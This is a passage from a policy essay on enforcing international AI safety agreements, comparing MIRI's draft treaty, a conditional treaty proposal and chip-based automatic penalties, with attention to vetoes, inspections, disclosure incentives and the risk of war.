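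Even then, people would have used the model for about three weeks without a report. Google might have avoided this by publishing on time, but it might also have published a thin report on the first day, which the secretariat would have had to accept unless the rules specified the contents. It could also have refused to sign such a demanding promise. Some testers, such as UK AISI, may have good reasons for confidentiality, so the design might have to let companies name government testers privately to the secretariat.

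### Less disclosure and friendlier rules

A company that expects punishment for what it discloses has a reason to disclose less. Australia might never have learned of the Medicare intrusion if OpenAI hadn't reported it. Publishing a precise threshold also carries a risk, because critics can quote it against the company.

The best response is to penalise concealment more heavily than the problem itself. Under a similar rule in American aviation, a pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can generally avoid a fine or a suspended licence, but the protection doesn't cover deliberate violations or crimes. This approach would suit accidents with AI agents. It would work less well for the promise to hold back a dangerous model, because a company that releases one after its own tests put the risk above its threshold has broken the promise deliberately.

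Another objection is that the largest companies will write the rules. They know the most about testing frontier models, and the six signatories of the September accord have already agreed to meet and work on standards. They could choose tests they already pass, or require paperwork smaller rivals can't afford. California's law reduces the risk to smaller rivals by applying its main duties only to large developers.

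Governments could also write more of the standards themselves. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports a recommendation that government AI safety institutes do this, since they could work faster than international standards organisations, though they may have less legitimacy. It also describes a proposal for public auditors to handle the most serious risks while accredited private firms run routine tests. Officials would still need the companies' expertise, so these measures would limit the companies' influence but not remove it.

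### MIRI's draft agreement, step by step

The most detailed enforcement rules in an AI treaty proposal come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California that considers human extinction a likely result of building superintelligence soon. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out the full text of an agreement that would halt progress towards superintelligence in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They accept that governments currently lack the political will to sign it.

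One proposed agreement would ban any AI training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval. Members would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (around $500,000 worth in 2025) at a declared and monitored site. These limits would give inspectors a clear standard, which company promises lack.

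An Executive Council governs the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. A technical body under the Council coordinates inspections. As an invented example, suppose Japanese satellites detect unexplained heat from a warehouse in Brazil, and both countries are members. Article XI would work as follows:

1. Japan notifies Brazil of its concern and informs the Council and the head of the technical body. Brazil must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days.
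2. If that doesn't resolve the matter, Japan can ask the Council for help. The Council can have the technical body gather documents and hold closed meetings. It can also order a challenge inspection, in which case Brazil must open the warehouse within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials can watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.
3. The Council rules on whether Brazil violated the agreement.
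4. If it did, the Council can impose more monitoring or restrictions, require Brazil to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which include sabotage and military strikes.

The five-day limit is half the maximum under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Scher and his co-authors think it may still be too long. But they set no deadline for the Council's ruling, so Brazil could answer on time and the case could still drag on, as Iran's did for years. The consequences aren't automatic either, since the Council may choose any of them or none.

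Surrendering hardware is probably the most useful penalty on the list. It makes the violation harder to repeat and, unlike sanctions, doesn't require other countries to give up trade. But it works only if Brazil hands over the chips or inspectors know where they are.

The agreement has a stronger rule for chips at declared sites. If the technical body can't get enough assurance of compliance, the operator must switch the chips off until the body can. This avoids a long argument over ambiguous evidence, because nobody has to prove a violation first. It also gives operators a strong reason to cooperate with inspectors.

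### Who could rule against the United States or China?

The Council decides by consensus, and the text doesn't bar a member from taking part in decisions about its own case. The United States could therefore block an inspection in Nevada or a ruling that an American company had broken the training limit, and China could do the same for its own sites. Russia's vetoes protected Syria in much the same way. Article XI could work against Brazil, but probably not against the two countries where most frontier development takes place.

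Scher and colleagues reply that an agreement has to reflect who holds power, since it can't work without both the United States and China. To protect itself, each country would also run its own independent verification, receive everything the technical body learns, and be free to act alone if it found a violation. Each would therefore rely on the other fearing its response. If Katzke and Futerman are right that well-informed states would see a race as mutually dangerous, that fear might be enough to deter violations.

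The veto makes a violation harder in one part of the agreement. Inspectors from both countries must give written approval for any training run between the two limits, so either country's inspectors can stop a run by refusing.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published by If Anyone Builds It as an online companion to a 2025 book about superintelligence, has almost the same enforcement articles but a different Council. This Council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and decides mostly by majority without a veto. Eight members could therefore send inspectors to a site in Nevada even if the United States objected. This design is better for holding powerful states to their promises, but those states would be less likely to sign the treaty.

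### Protective actions and the risk of war

Article XII of MIRI's draft allows stronger action than any step on the response scale. If there is credible evidence that a state or anyone else is developing superintelligence, or is about to, a member may take "necessary and proportionate" action to stop it. This could mean hacking the project, seizing its chips or bombing its hardware. Members may act against targets outside the agreement as well as within it, without waiting for the Council to rule.

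The article also requires a member to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council before it acts, except in emergencies. The member must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not seize territory or try to change the government. Other members promise not to retaliate against measured action, and the Council reviews each case afterwards.

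The strongest objection is that this could start a war. A nuclear-armed state whose data centres had just been bombed might well retaliate, whatever it had promised. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), also by MIRI staff, rates the risk of war as high if countries slow one another's AI development by threatening sabotage, and low under an internationally agreed halt. The draft agreement combines the two by letting members defend a halt with sabotage.

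Scher and his co-authors answer that states will consider force anyway if they believe their survival is at stake, so it is safer to agree on limits and make the threat clear in advance. They cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the June 2025 air strikes on Iran and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. These cases show that governments act without a treaty's permission. But neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, so the cases provide little evidence about a strike on China or the United States.

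The legal basis is also uncertain. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers disagree about how far it allows states to act before an attack. States outside the agreement wouldn't have accepted its rules. The later review is limited too, because the United States could veto any Council resolution condemning an American strike.

### A treaty that leaves enforcement to states

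Scholefield and colleagues propose a milder treaty, in which companies could keep developing advanced models under supervision. AI safety institutes would set a threshold of computing power and test every model above it during development. If they concluded a model posed an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make sure the company paused its development. For example, if tests showed that a half-trained American model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the US government would have to stop the training.

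Enforcing the commitments through national law would close the largest gap in the Seoul commitments, which is that each company judges its own risk. Governments also already have courts, police and regulators, which an international body would lack. The nuclear and chemical treaties rely on national law in a similar way.

But the treaty sets no penalty for a government that refuses to act. The paper's abstract describes the institutes as having "authority to pause development", while the treaty's provisions give states "ultimate responsibility" for enforcement, including pauses. A government that sees its leading company as an asset against a rival might reject the institutes' conclusion.

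It would also be easy to dispute whether a risk was unacceptable, because current tests can't certify that a model is safe. The paper discusses two ways to reduce this problem. One is to design tests whose results policymakers would find hard to dismiss, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. The other is to require the developer to show that its model is safe, so that doubt about its safety leads to a pause.

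| | Conditional treaty | MIRI's draft agreement | Book companion's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who rules on a state's violation | Nobody named | United States and China, by consensus | 15-member Council, by majority |
| Time limit for an explanation | None | Five days | Five days |
| Stated consequences for a state | None | More monitoring, loss of hardware, sanctions, protective actions | The same |
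| Can the United States or China block a ruling? | No ruling to block | Yes | Not alone |

Leaving out penalties may attract more members, since states hesitate to join an agreement that could punish them. The usual response is to put states that stay out at a disadvantage too. Scholefield and her co-authors describe a plan by Robert Trager and others for an international organisation that would certify each country's oversight of AI. Certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. A country that stopped enforcing the rules could lose its certificate and face the same restrictions, so the measure would both attract members and punish violations. MIRI's draft creates a similar incentive by allowing only members to obtain AI chips through legal trade.

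They also cite research that found treaties more effective when they dealt with trade or finance and contained enforcement mechanisms. But states may accept strong enforcement mainly where they already expect to comply. Downs and his co-authors made a similar argument about shallow agreements. Trade penalties also work only if the countries imposing them have large markets. If the United States and China both stayed out, the remaining members would probably lose more from the restrictions than those two countries would.

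### Penalties fixed in advance

All of these treaties rely on someone choosing to respond after a breach, when partnerships, rivalry and fear of escalation discourage action. The alternative is to agree on the response beforehand, as the parties to the 2015 Iran deal did with its snapback clause.

A penalty can also be much milder if it is certain to follow a detected breach. In the earlier example, a company gained 100 from a breach, and the penalty had to exceed 1,250 to deter it because a response was so unlikely. If every detected breach led to a response, any penalty above 125 would be enough. A government might be willing to impose the smaller penalty even if it would never impose the larger one.

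Computer chips could even apply the penalty automatically. Aarne and Petrie distinguish agreements in which chips only verify compliance, leaving states to retaliate in other ways, from agreements in which the chips enforce international rules. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest revoking the licences that chips need to operate, or having chips deactivate themselves when they reach a computing limit. Scher and colleagues mention a version in which every new chip needs regular approval from several countries. If one country left the agreement, the others would stop approving its chips. The chips would stop working unless governments agreed to renew them, so governments would no longer have to agree on a punishment.

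*Treaty-Following AI* proposes building governments' AI agents to refuse instructions that would break a treaty, which would prevent some violations. An agent told to attack another country's electricity grid would refuse if a treaty prohibited such attacks. The other parties would still need to know that a government hadn't kept a second agent without this restriction.

Automatic penalties do the most damage when the evidence is wrong. Suppose inspectors monitor 1,000 sites, of which 20 are breaking the rules. Their test catches 90 per cent of violators and wrongly flags 5 per cent of innocent sites. It would flag 18 violators and 49 innocent sites, so 73 per cent of the penalties would fall on innocent operators. Requiring a site to fail a second, independent test of the same quality before it is penalised would reduce that share to about 13 per cent, but about four violators would escape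 instead of two, and the response would take longer.

A shutdown mechanism also creates new dangers. Scher and his co-authors mention "mutual killswitches" that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's data centres. Either country could use them in an unrelated crisis, and a hacker who gained control of them could use them at any time. Businesses and hospitals that relied on those data centres would lose service along with the violator.

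It therefore makes sense to automate mild, reversible responses and leave severe ones to human judgement. MIRI's draft already has a similar rule for its limits on training. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can tighten the limits immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. An automatic pause at a suspected site could work the same way, giving inspectors time to check the evidence.

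The parties would still have to decide what happens on day 31 if the Council can't agree. If the pause ends, a guilty Council member could wait it out by withholding its vote. If the pause continues, a member could withhold its vote to keep an innocent rival's data centre closed.
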